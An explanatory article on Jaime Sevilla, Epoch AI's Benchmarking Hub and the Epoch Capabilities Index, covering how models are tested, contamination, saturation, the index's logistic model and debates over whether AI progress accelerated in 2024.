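# Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub and what benchmarks can show about AI progress

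## Why did Jaime Sevilla's institute start testing AI models itself?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on how artificial intelligence is developing and publishes most of it for anyone to use. Jaime Sevilla, a Spanish researcher with a background in mathematics and computer science, co-founded it in 2022 and has led it since. In its first two years, the institute mainly studied what goes into AI models, above all computation, and used that data to make forecasts. On 27 November 2024, it opened the AI Benchmarking Hub, a public website with results from tests that Epoch itself runs on leading models.

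Sevilla began collecting data on AI models before he founded Epoch. Henshall (2024), in *The Epoch AI Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, a profile for TIME, traced this work to the doctorate in artificial intelligence that Sevilla started at the University of Aberdeen in 2020. Sevilla was surprised to find nobody systematically tracking trends in machine learning. He and Pablo Villalobos, who had attended the same high school, spent their spare hours going through hundreds of papers and recording how much computation and data each important model had needed. Sevilla then paused the doctorate, called for volunteers, published the results with them in early 2022 and raised money from philanthropic donors to found Epoch that April.

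Epoch AI's seven founders set out two lines of research in *Announcing Epoch*: trends in machine learning, and quantitative forecasts of when AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They did not list testing models. Sevilla was the director then and still held that title in 2024. Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* listed him as executive director in March 2026, and its *Jaime Sevilla* page listed him as chief executive officer by December 2026.

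### Terms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating point operation (FLOP), in which a computer adds or multiplies two numbers. Companies often don't publish the figure, so Epoch estimates it from what it can learn about which chips they used, how many and for how long.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. A model trained on the answers can repeat them without being able to work them out, so its score is too high.

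A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation by dividing the gap between the first- and fifth-best models on a benchmark by the standard error of that gap (roughly, the difference that noise alone tends to produce). Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is this ratio, so it approaches 1 as the gap disappears. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, meaning the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors.

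That count may overstate saturation in the strict sense. The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models bunched at 30% can look as saturated as five bunched at 98%. Akhtar and colleagues call the first case stagnation and concede that it is often hard to separate from saturation in practice. They also found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public questions and those with hidden ones, although only eight of the 60 were hidden. This result is plausible because hiding the questions guards against contamination but doesn't stop models from getting better.

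### What does the compute buy?

Sevilla explained most clearly to Daniel Filan why Epoch began benchmarking, in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, an episode of the podcast AXRP published on 4 October 2024, seven weeks before the hub opened. When Filan asked how AI was progressing, Sevilla discussed inputs and outputs separately. On inputs, he said the training compute of notable models was growing about fourfold a year, while the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. He said outputs were harder to quantify, so he gave examples instead. Image generators had gone from vague blobs to photorealism in four years, and he now used ChatGPT daily.

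The same contrast came up when the two of them worked out how large a training run could get. TSMC was then making about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips a year, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, and 100 days is about 10^7 seconds. Multiplying these gives 10^28 FLOP, which Sevilla put at a thousand times the training compute of GPT-4. Epoch estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra took 5×10^25 FLOP to train, so with compute growing fourfold a year, the trend would reach 10^28 FLOP just under four years after Gemini Ultra.

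But Sevilla couldn't say what such a model would be able to do. Researchers had formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its size and the amount of text in its training data. However, a lower loss doesn't show which jobs a model has become able to do. When Filan asked what people should look at to understand what a given loss means, Sevilla said he had no good answer.

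Epoch had already tried to bridge this gap. *The Direct Approach* estimated how much compute a model would need before readers could no longer tell its writing from a human's, even over something as long as a scientific manuscript. Filan put the resulting range at 10^30 to 3×10^35 FLOP. Sevilla treated this as an upper bound, because imitating a person perfectly is harder than writing something useful, and he warned against taking the numbers very seriously. His own guess for AI that could take part in the economy as a fellow worker was spread about evenly between 10^26 and 10^36 FLOP. Crossing that range would take more than sixteen years even if compute kept growing fourfold every year, which he did not expect to last much beyond the end of the decade, so the forecast is little help to someone deciding whether to prepare for mass automation now or later.

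Economists had approached the problem differently, by rating which tasks at work AI could take over. Sevilla's colleague David Owen reviewed this work in Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation*. Some researchers scored the features of each task, some matched task descriptions against AI patents, and some asked AI experts to predict when automation would happen. Owen compared several of the published ratings, occupation by occupation. Among the ratings designed for AI, the two that agreed best had a correlation of about 0.28, which means one explained only 8% of the variance in the other. The other pairs showed no correlation.

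Sevilla told Filan that a reliable ordering of tasks from more to less automatable would be "the holy grail" for Epoch. He said the work so far had not been very good and that every piece of it disagreed with every other. Owen's review was somewhat less harsh. It reported evidence that firms more exposed to AI had changed their hiring in the direction that three of the ratings would predict, and it described case studies with measurable gains, such as a 14% rise in productivity among customer support agents. But Owen agreed that no existing method could predict when AI would improve productivity by a given amount on a given task. He thought recent benchmarks were a promising place to start, but left open how a benchmark score would translate into automation.

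Sevilla then brought up Epoch's own benchmarking programme, which was already under way. Its purposes were to get a better sense of how fast AI was progressing in different fields and to try to fill the gap he had just described: "what should I expect a 10^28 FLOP model to be able to do?" He did not think anyone had a really good answer yet, and he did not promise that the programme would find one.

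Epoch had used a version of the method before to estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Google had not published Gemini Ultra's training compute, so Epoch first estimated it from the hardware that Google probably had. Epoch then made a second estimate from the benchmark scores that Google had released, based on how earlier models' scores had risen with compute. The two estimates were close, though Sevilla allowed that the final figure could be off by a factor of five. Forecasting extends the same relationship to predict the scores of models that nobody has trained yet from the compute they would use.

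The forecast needs models whose compute is known, but Sevilla complained that the leading labs were increasingly reluctant to disclose it. If Epoch infers a model's compute partly from its test scores, that model isn't independent evidence of how scores depend on compute.

### The launch of 27 November 2024

Epoch AI (2024) launched the hub with two benchmarks. GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. MATH Level 5 contains the hardest questions from a collection of high-school competition problems. The announcement is credited to "the Epoch AI team", not to Sevilla, so its arguments are the institute's, and their emphasis differs from what Sevilla had told Filan.

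The team wrote that it wanted to track the hardest and most informative benchmarks. In the hub's later FAQ, Epoch AI gave more practical reasons for the first two benchmarks: they were convenient to run, researchers and practitioners used them often, and models had not yet saturated them. On the same page, Epoch describes one of the two, MATH Level 5, as "now reaching saturation" and says it added a harder set of competition problems for that reason. It also warns readers to be especially careful about contamination with MATH Level 5, because developers have trained many models further on mathematical material that may overlap with the test. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*, published soon after the hub's launch, described existing tests of AI reasoning as close to saturation and often affected by contamination.

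The announcement mainly argued for independent testing. People who follow AI often have to rely on what the labs report about their own models, and the labs have an incentive to report flattering scores. Epoch offered results from an outsider who tests every model in a standard way, which also makes scores easier to compare. Small changes in a prompt's wording or the test settings can sometimes shift a score significantly, so two labs can both report honestly and still publish scores that aren't comparable. A single tester with consistent settings removes much of that problem, but not contamination, which happens during training, before any outside tester sees the model.

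The hub also included Epoch's existing data on models, which an ordinary league table lacks. Users could plot scores against a model's training compute, its developer, or whether the public could download it, and they could download the underlying data for their own analysis. This part of the launch was closest to what Sevilla had said in October. Epoch follows the same thinking when it chooses models to test. It puts the newest models from the main labs first, but is also interested in models for which it has a compute estimate, so that it can study how performance varies with scale.

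The team promised more models in the coming months, along with the models' written reasoning on individual questions and closer study of how scores improve with compute, both in training and while a model is answering. It also said it would add FrontierMath, Epoch's own mathematics benchmark, and two tests involving programming, SWE-Bench-Verified and SciCodeBench. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page lists FrontierMath and SWE-Bench-Verified among the tests that Epoch runs itself, but not SciCodeBench. By the time of that listing, the hub had been overhauled, in February 2025, and 59 benchmarks fed into the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's single scale of model capability.

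Epoch made stronger claims for benchmarking after the launch. In its 2024 impact report, which is unsigned and is also a fundraising appeal, the institute called the trend in benchmark scores "the most important leading indicator of AI impact" and promised to hold the major labs to account for their results. The claim about impact went well beyond what Sevilla had told Filan, and beyond Owen's review, which had left the link between benchmark scores and automation as an open problem. The claim may turn out to be right, but at the time it was closer to a working assumption than a finding.

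The stated purpose has broadened too. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, an August 2026 Epoch AI newsletter by one of Sevilla's colleagues, lists the questions behind much of the current work. They include whether AI can do a whole job and not just parts of it, whether it can carry out AI research, and whether it can come up with new ideas. One question still concerns computation, specifically how much models gain from thinking for longer, but none is about what a training run of a given size would produce.

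### Sevilla's test for a benchmark

In *What is Epoch?*, published on 5 June 2025, Sevilla wrote that Epoch AI's main criterion for taking on a benchmark is "whether it will improve the public's understanding of AI's trajectory". He explained that Epoch had applied this criterion to FrontierMath, which OpenAI had commissioned, because difficult mathematics would help to show how far AI could solve new and hard reasoning problems. He judged that the project had succeeded, since FrontierMath had become a popular measure of AI capabilities.

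This is a looser test than the question about 10^28 FLOP, and almost any hard, well-made benchmark could pass it. Popularity is an imperfect sign that a benchmark has passed, because people can share a score widely while misreading it.

Sevilla wrote that, by default, most information about AI stays with a few people who work closely on the technology, while policymakers, journalists, other industries and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view. He gave this as the reason for Epoch's data collection, but it also explains his hesitation about evaluating models for the labs before their release, which Epoch was considering. He saw the appeal, since the work would have improved Epoch's expertise, but he worried that confidentiality agreements would stop Epoch from sharing what it learned with the public.

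Epoch's staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for society, and Sevilla called the organisation "decidedly neutral" on whether AI should advance. The departures he mentioned show how widely staff views differ. One co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, left to start the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, while another, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three other employees to start Mechanize, a company that aims to enable the automation of work.

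This neutrality applies to the aims of Epoch's work, not its effects. Sevilla accepted that many of Epoch's projects may advance the state of the art, and he was willing to take on projects that speed AI up or slow it down as long as their primary purpose is public understanding. That will do little to reassure a critic who thinks faster progress is dangerous, since a demanding benchmark gives developers a target whatever its makers intended. The year before, Sevilla had conceded to Filan that a better understanding of AI helps people build better AI, though he thought the companies already knew much of what Epoch published. He also told Filan that some days he woke up thinking society would be better off going slowly, and other days that it should go a bit faster. The neutral position was still the institute's policy on Epoch AI's *Support us* page in November 2026.

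## How does the hub produce a score, and how does it combine scores into one scale?

Suppose Epoch AI wants to test a newly released language model on GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark that the hub opened with. Developers usually train a base model, which continues text, and then train it further to follow instructions. Epoch tests only the instruction-following version, so its result for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B comes from Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. Epoch also needs access to the model so that it can run the test, which rules out models that a company keeps for internal use.

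Epoch runs the test in Inspect, an open-source program from the UK government that puts each question to the model, records the reply and grades it. Epoch prompts the model to reason step by step but gives it no worked examples. It leaves the system prompt (standing instructions that come before a user's question) empty. It keeps the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, at the developer's default. Defaults can differ, so models from different developers may be tested at different temperatures.

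A model gets credit for a GPQA Diamond question only if it gives its choice in the form "Answer:" followed by a letter. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs and open-mistral-7b averaged 13%, both below the 25% expected from random guessing. Epoch attributes these results to poor formatting, so a very low score doesn't necessarily show that a model knows little science.

A model's answers vary randomly, so it may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and 8 times on MATH Level 5, then plots the average with one standard error on either side. If the errors are roughly normal, this interval misses the true average about a third of the time, so a small gap between two models' intervals is only weak evidence that one model is better.

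In December 2024, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu estimated that evaluations could cost on the order of $1,000 to $10,000 per model, especially with long or repeated runs (Pillay, 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*).

### What Epoch publishes

Epoch rebuilt this process in February 2025. The charts changed little, but Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) announced that readers could now open a log of each run, with the prompt, the model's reply and the score for every question. Epoch also began sharing its testing code, released a software library for querying the results, and said it could often add a model on the day it was released.

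A reader who doubts a score can look in the logs for the questions where the model lost marks. But Epoch AI withholds the logs for MATH Level 5 because of a copyright question, and for FrontierMath it shows only the model's work on ten public problems. The published code is only "extremely close" to what Epoch ran. Epoch records the exact version internally and has said it plans to publish that too.

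Epoch takes many of the hub's results from official leaderboards or other primary sources. It does this when a benchmark is widely used and rigorous but too expensive for Epoch to run, and it favours benchmarks that resemble economically valuable work. It links each figure to its source but relies on the benchmark's creators to check submissions. These results are harder to compare than results from a single tester, because the prompts and the software around the model can vary between entries.

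### A ten-point disagreement

Epoch gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example of conflicting scores. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points.

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, which is more than three of Epoch's standard errors. Even if Anthropic's figure had an independent error of the same size, the gap would be 2.4 times the standard error of the difference, about 4.2 points.

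Epoch suspects that differences in evaluation settings explain the gap. It can't say which ones, because organisations that report scores often leave out the prompt and temperature they used. Finding out would require rerunning the model with Anthropic's settings, then changing them one at a time until the score fell to Epoch's. Without those settings, we can say only that the choice of procedure could plausibly shift a score by ten points, not that either figure is wrong. Epoch's figure is better for comparing models, provided the other models' figures also come from Epoch.

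### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Consistent testing doesn't help once a benchmark is saturated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks so that the scale continues after any one of them is saturated. Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and David Atanasov of Epoch wrote the paper with Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, which funded the work. Sevilla is not an author. The index is a separate product, and Epoch AI holds full rights to it.

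The method gives each model one number for its capability, C. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and relates them by

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The formula shows how a benchmark can hide progress near its ceiling, where the same gain in capability adds less to the score. At a slope of 1, a model at the benchmark's difficulty should score 50% and a model one unit above it 73%, a gain of 23 points. Going from six units above to seven should raise the score only from 99.75% to 99.91%. That gain of 0.16 points is about a third of one question on a 200-question test.

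*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates the same effect. In its author's simplified model, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would place an AI model at about 161.6 on the index, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. The author warns against taking the exact curves seriously, but the logistic formula also predicts this fivefold loss of precision, since its curve is about five times flatter at 95% than at 50%.

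The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can separate. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, but it saturates sooner.

Models tested on more than one benchmark connect the benchmarks' scales. For example, two benchmarks might both have a slope of 1. On the older one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. On the newer one, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, which puts C two units above B. C is then four units above A, even though A and C have no benchmark in common, and the newer benchmark is four units harder than the older one.

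Real slopes are unknown, so the method must estimate them from many overlapping results, along with each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings, and dropped any model with three or fewer scores. They then searched for the values that came closest to reproducing those scores. Epoch's staff explained in the discussion beneath *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that they keep saturated tests such as MMLU and WinoGrande to extend the scale back in time.

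Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch sets both by convention, placing the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An index value of 160 therefore doesn't mean a model is twice as capable as one at 80.

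### What one number leaves out

A single capability number predicts benchmark results surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation in models' results. The errors followed a pattern, though, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

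Epoch now also publishes separate indices for some fields. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, while Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Someone who used the general index to choose a model for writing code would have picked the one with the lower software engineering score.

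The index gives a partial answer to the question Sevilla put to Daniel Filan in 2024, about what to expect from a model trained with 10^28 FLOP. Ho and colleagues examined three families of Meta's Llama models, each built with a single training recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 of the paper's units each time the natural logarithm of training compute rose by one. Sevilla had said that 10^28 FLOP was a thousand times GPT-4's compute. With methods held fixed, that increase would add 0.168 × ln(1000), or about 1.16 units. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, so the extra compute should raise capability by slightly more than the gap between them. The lowest and highest of the three families' estimates give a range of 0.8 to 1.3 times that gap.

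This extrapolates a long way beyond any Llama model, and it leaves out better training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated that such improvements cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, but their estimates ranged from no reduction to fiftyfold. The answer is also in index units, while Sevilla wanted to know what the model would be able to do. An employer couldn't work out from another GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump which jobs the model could take over.

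### The 2026 revision and the latest scores

In November 2026, Epoch changed how it fits the index. Alexander Barry, who made the change with Emilia Álvarez, announced it in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026). He had written about the index as an independent statistician before joining Epoch in May 2026 to manage it.

The new method uses the same logistic formula as the older one, but it estimates how probable each possible value is for a model, given the scores and the assumptions, rather than finding a single best value. Epoch AI publishes the average of those values and a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability. The new method also allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others, and it includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where the curve is steep enough to be informative.

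Epoch can now estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it was more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Among models stronger than GPT-4, the revision changed scores by about one point on average.

The new method can't use perfect scores as they are, because it assumes that scores scatter around the logistic curve according to a beta distribution, which can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch therefore treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that the results depend on that cut-off. The choice could matter because, at a slope of 1 in the formula, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a gap of 6.9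 units between capability and difficulty, while 99.99% corresponds to 9.2, and either could stand in for the same perfect result. How much the cut-off changes a model's published score depends on the model's other results, but the problem will grow as models get more perfect scores.

As of 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the index, at 174, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 169. Lee had earlier given Astra 166. Epoch refits all the data when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if it has no new results. Astra's three-point change is large compared with Fable's five-point lead, so a quoted index value needs a date.

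### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit put the break on 8 April 2024, with progress of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. When Epoch repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the date of the break from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines beat one in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra line.

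That is decent but not overwhelming evidence of a bend. Using similar data, Ho and colleagues found a speed-up of 1.95 times, just below the twofold threshold they had set for declaring an acceleration. On simulated data with no acceleration, their detector still gave a false positive 38% of the time on average.

Epoch links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first of them, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, slightly after the latest date Epoch gave for the break. This may be because the method fits two lines that have to meet. If reasoning models made scores jump suddenly, the best fit could place the break before the jump.

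Later work by Epoch AI supports that reading. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both a one-off jump and a faster trend among reasoning models. In a newer analysis of the index, Epoch estimated that the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the best other models by 6.

### Are index points a real unit?

Claiming that progress doubled in speed requires a scale on which a point always represents the same amount of capability. Epoch AI describes the index as linear in this sense, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this, arguing that the equal steps come from the logistic curve Epoch chose and that nobody has measured them.

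We can stretch the capability scale unevenly, keeping the models in the same order, and still predict exactly the same scores if we bend every benchmark's curve to match. Steady progress of 1, 2, 3, 4 on one scale could then be 1, 2, 4, 8 on the other. Only the assumption that all benchmarks share the logistic shape rules out the second version, and the essay's author doubts that they do.

The author concedes that using another plausible curve for every benchmark would leave the broad picture much the same. The larger worry is that people design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so the tests change along with the models. If recent benchmarks distort the scale in a way that older ones didn't, steady progress could look like acceleration.

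A smooth distortion can't produce a sudden break, however, because it multiplies the speeds just before and just after a given date by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged. This is a strong reply only if the data show a sharp break, and 17 points can't establish one. Epoch's original analysis didn't test the two lines against smooth exponential growth. When Epoch compared eight kinds of curve in April 2026, the separate lines for reasoning and other models did best overall, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well.

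The objection applies more strongly to the figures of 14 and 6 points a year. In Epoch's data, the best non-reasoning models score from about 126 to 138 on the index, and the best reasoning models start at about 137, so the two rates cover almost separate parts of the scale. If points above 137 are easier to gain than points below it, the same difference would appear without any real speed-up.

### What METR's measure adds

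METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar unit, time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Ho and colleagues fitted a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from capability, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

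Progress on METR's measure also sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October of that year, compared with about 90% in April for the index. This partly answers the objection, since the acceleration isn't unique to Epoch's formula. The answer would be stronger if the two estimates were closer in size and date.

The comparison doesn't settle the question of units. Minutes are a real unit of time, but the acceleration appears in the logarithm of minutes, where going from one minute to two counts as the same advance as going from one day to two. Treating those steps as equal may be reasonable, but it is another assumption. The close match between the measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both rise with release date and would correlate to some extent even if they measured different skills. The essay's author suggests that both could share a distortion, since people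 built both sets of tests while watching the same models improve.

Epoch's April 2026 report gives another reason for caution. The index, the time horizon and a separate mathematics index all accelerated, but all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. An index built from WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

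## What does Sevilla think benchmarks can and cannot show?

Sevilla treats benchmark scores as a fairly good guide to a model's scale but a poor guide to when it will become useful. He expressed these views briefly in an October 2024 interview, a post on X that December and an email to a journalist a year later. Most of Epoch's detailed arguments about saturation, contamination and real work come from his colleagues, who don't always agree with one another.

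### Working backwards from a score

In October 2024, Sevilla told Filan that a model's scale was one of the best available predictors of its performance, and that training compute was the best way to measure scale. If compute predicts scores, then scores can also be used to estimate compute, as Epoch did for Gemini Ultra.

For each benchmark, Epoch extrapolated the trend from other models to work out how much compute a model would need to match Gemini Ultra's score.

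As an invented example, suppose a benchmark score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 60%. A new model that scores 77% is 17 points ahead, which corresponds to about 50 times (10^1.7) as much compute, or 5×10^25 FLOP. Epoch settled on the same figure for Gemini Ultra.

In this example, a 7-point error in the score would change the compute estimate by a factor of five, and the two published GPQA Diamond scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by 10 points. Using several benchmarks averages out some of these errors, and Epoch also had the hardware estimate as a separate check. Sevilla's margin of error is a factor of five, so the true value could be anywhere from 10^25 to 2.5×10^26 FLOP. At fourfold annual growth, compute increases by a factor of five in about 14 months.

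Better training methods could make the estimate of Gemini Ultra's compute too high. Sevilla described a threefold improvement each year. If the comparison models were a year older than Gemini Ultra, it could score as well as a model of their generation trained with three times as much compute. Epoch would then overestimate Gemini Ultra's compute threefold unless it corrected for the improvement.

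The method works even if the benchmarks test nothing useful. It would work with a vocabulary quiz, provided larger models did predictably better on it. So its success doesn't help answer Sevilla's question of what a 10^28 FLOP model could do.

### Surprise at o3

When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, available models solved 2% of its problems. A month later, OpenAI, which had commissioned the benchmark, announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2%. Sevilla wrote on X that this was "far better than our team expected so soon after release", as Pillay reported.

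His remark was about how fast scores had risen, not what o3 could do outside the test. The score alone doesn't show whether o3 could solve research-level problems, because about a quarter of the questions were at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, went further and told Pillay that a system able to solve FrontierMath would be within a couple of years of automating many other areas of science and engineering.

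### The email about FrontierScience

Sevilla was more sceptical in December 2025, when OpenAI released FrontierScience, a benchmark of questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77.1% on the easier tier and 25.3% on the harder one, which PhD scientists had written to resemble research. Miles Wang, who led the work at OpenAI, said a model scoring close to 100% on the harder tier would be a very good collaborator for scientists.

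In an email to TIME, Sevilla wrote that he expected FrontierScience scores to correlate highly with existing work and to be "not that informative about when the models will be actually useful" in research. He added that "it's very hard to do otherwise with a benchmark". He still thought FrontierScience looked like a good addition.

Those views are compatible. A new test that ranks models in the same order as the old ones adds little information about which is better, but it can still separate models after the old tests no longer can. However, FrontierScience can't reliably detect small differences between models. Its harder tier has only 60 questions, so a score of 25% has a standard error of about 5.6 points if we treat the questions as a random sample. GPT-5.2 did almost no better than GPT-5 on that tier, but the test could have missed a real improvement of several points.

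The correlation's implications for usefulness depend on its cause. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, described two possible causes in Epoch AI's newsletter in August 2026 but didn't decide between them. Models may have some general ability, comparable to IQ in people, that raises all their scores together. Or companies may be improving their models in each area separately, for example by buying training data for it. In the second case, progress on tested subjects would be weak evidence of progress on work that nobody had tested or trained for.

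Wang also acknowledged that FrontierScience leaves out important parts of science, since its questions are text-only and can't test whether a model can carry out an experiment. Sevilla points to a broader limitation that is harder to fix by adding questions. In a benchmark, someone has already chosen the problem and knows how to grade it, whereas much of research consists of finding such a problem.

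### Is saturation a problem?

GPQA, the question set that includes GPQA Diamond, went from difficult to nearly solved in about two years. GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023 and GPT-5.2 later scored 92%, according to OpenAI figures in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. Under the logistic formula behind Epoch's index, another gain in capability as large as the one between those two models would raise the score only from 92% to 99.5%.

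MATH Level 5 also became saturated, so Epoch AI added the harder Mock AIME 2024–2025. Akhtar and colleagues' study of 60 benchmarks suggests that saturation is widespread.

Sevilla's surprise at o3 fits this pattern, but Burnham, not Sevilla, argued that saturation matters less than people think. "A saturated benchmark is not a problem," he said on Epoch AI's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*. Even if models saturate a benchmark before it comes out, he argued, its makers have replaced a vague impression of progress with a definite result about what models can do.

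Burnham also thought that people were overreacting to a recent jump in the ability of coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. GPT-4 and the first reasoning models had brought similar jumps, and each time people came up with harder tests. GPQA predates reasoning models, yet by his reckoning it lasted until the winter of 2025. His rule for whether anything is left to test was that if you spend half a day trying to get an AI system to do a task you want done and it still fails, you can make a benchmark out of that task.

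His colleague Tom Adamczewski was developing MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models must rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code. He had intended it to be very hard, but models mastered many of the early tasks before it was released. The hardest task they could definitely complete was to rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. Burnham counted this as a success for benchmarking, because Epoch had learned something unexpected about AI.

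Anson Ho, who hosted the discussion, said that new benchmarks can cost millions of dollars to build and that even good ones may last only a year or two. Adamczewski replied that knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, so the benefits may keep up with the costs.

Burnham's argument works if the question is whether AI can do a particular kind of task. But a saturated benchmark gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, so it can't show how fast the best models are improving. To help the public follow AI's trajectory, as Sevilla's criterion requires, Epoch has to keep adding tests that models haven't mastered, and these get more expensive as models saturate the existing ones.

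### Keeping the answers out of training data

Epoch's documentation and staff, not Sevilla's remarks above, describe its protections against contamination. The simplest is that Epoch keeps most FrontierMath problems private, so developers can't pick them up when they collect training data from the web.

The hub's logs are public, so the questions and answers in them could easily end up in training data. Epoch AI therefore makes visitors solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs.

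The CAPTCHA reduces accidental collection, but a person can still get through and copy the questions. It also doesn't protect copies elsewhere on the web. Epoch has to show even private questions to a model to test it. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions, and Epoch has to trust it not to train on them.

A developer can also raise a score without seeing the questions, by training heavily on similar ones. Burnham uses the term "benchmaxxing" for putting high scores ahead of the abilities that a benchmark is supposed to measure. Keeping the questions secret helps less here because, as he pointed out on the podcast, a company might happen to buy training material that closely resembles a hidden benchmark.

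One partial check is to test models on something new. Epoch's SpireClimb benchmark has models play the video game Slay the Spire. The game is nearly a decade old and models have a lot of knowledge about it, so Epoch's researchers also tested them on the sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel, according to *The Epoch Brief*.

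The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so Astra's two win rates aren't directly comparable. We can roughly adjust for this by comparing Astra with the best human players, who win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and about 95% in the sequel. Astra's win rate was about 20% of theirs in the original and 37% in the sequel. If Astra had relied mainly on remembered advice about the original, we would expect that share to fall. This is decent evidence that Astra can play a less familiar game, but it doesn't rule out that Astra was trained on similar games.

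### From scores to useful work

Epoch's staff disagree about why high scores haven't led to larger effects on the economy. Burnham thinks people often expect more from a benchmark than its tasks can justify. In his view, a high GPQA score shows that a model can answer other self-contained science questions of that kind, but not how much it would help a working scientist.

Adamczewski is less sure that careful reading solves the problem. He said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer half of GPQA's questions correctly, he would have predicted much bigger economic and social effects than followed. He suspects that some of the complexity of long, real tasks is inherently hard to fit into a benchmark. Sevilla's comment about FrontierScience is closer to this view than to Burnham's, because Sevilla also thought the difficulty applied to benchmarks in general.

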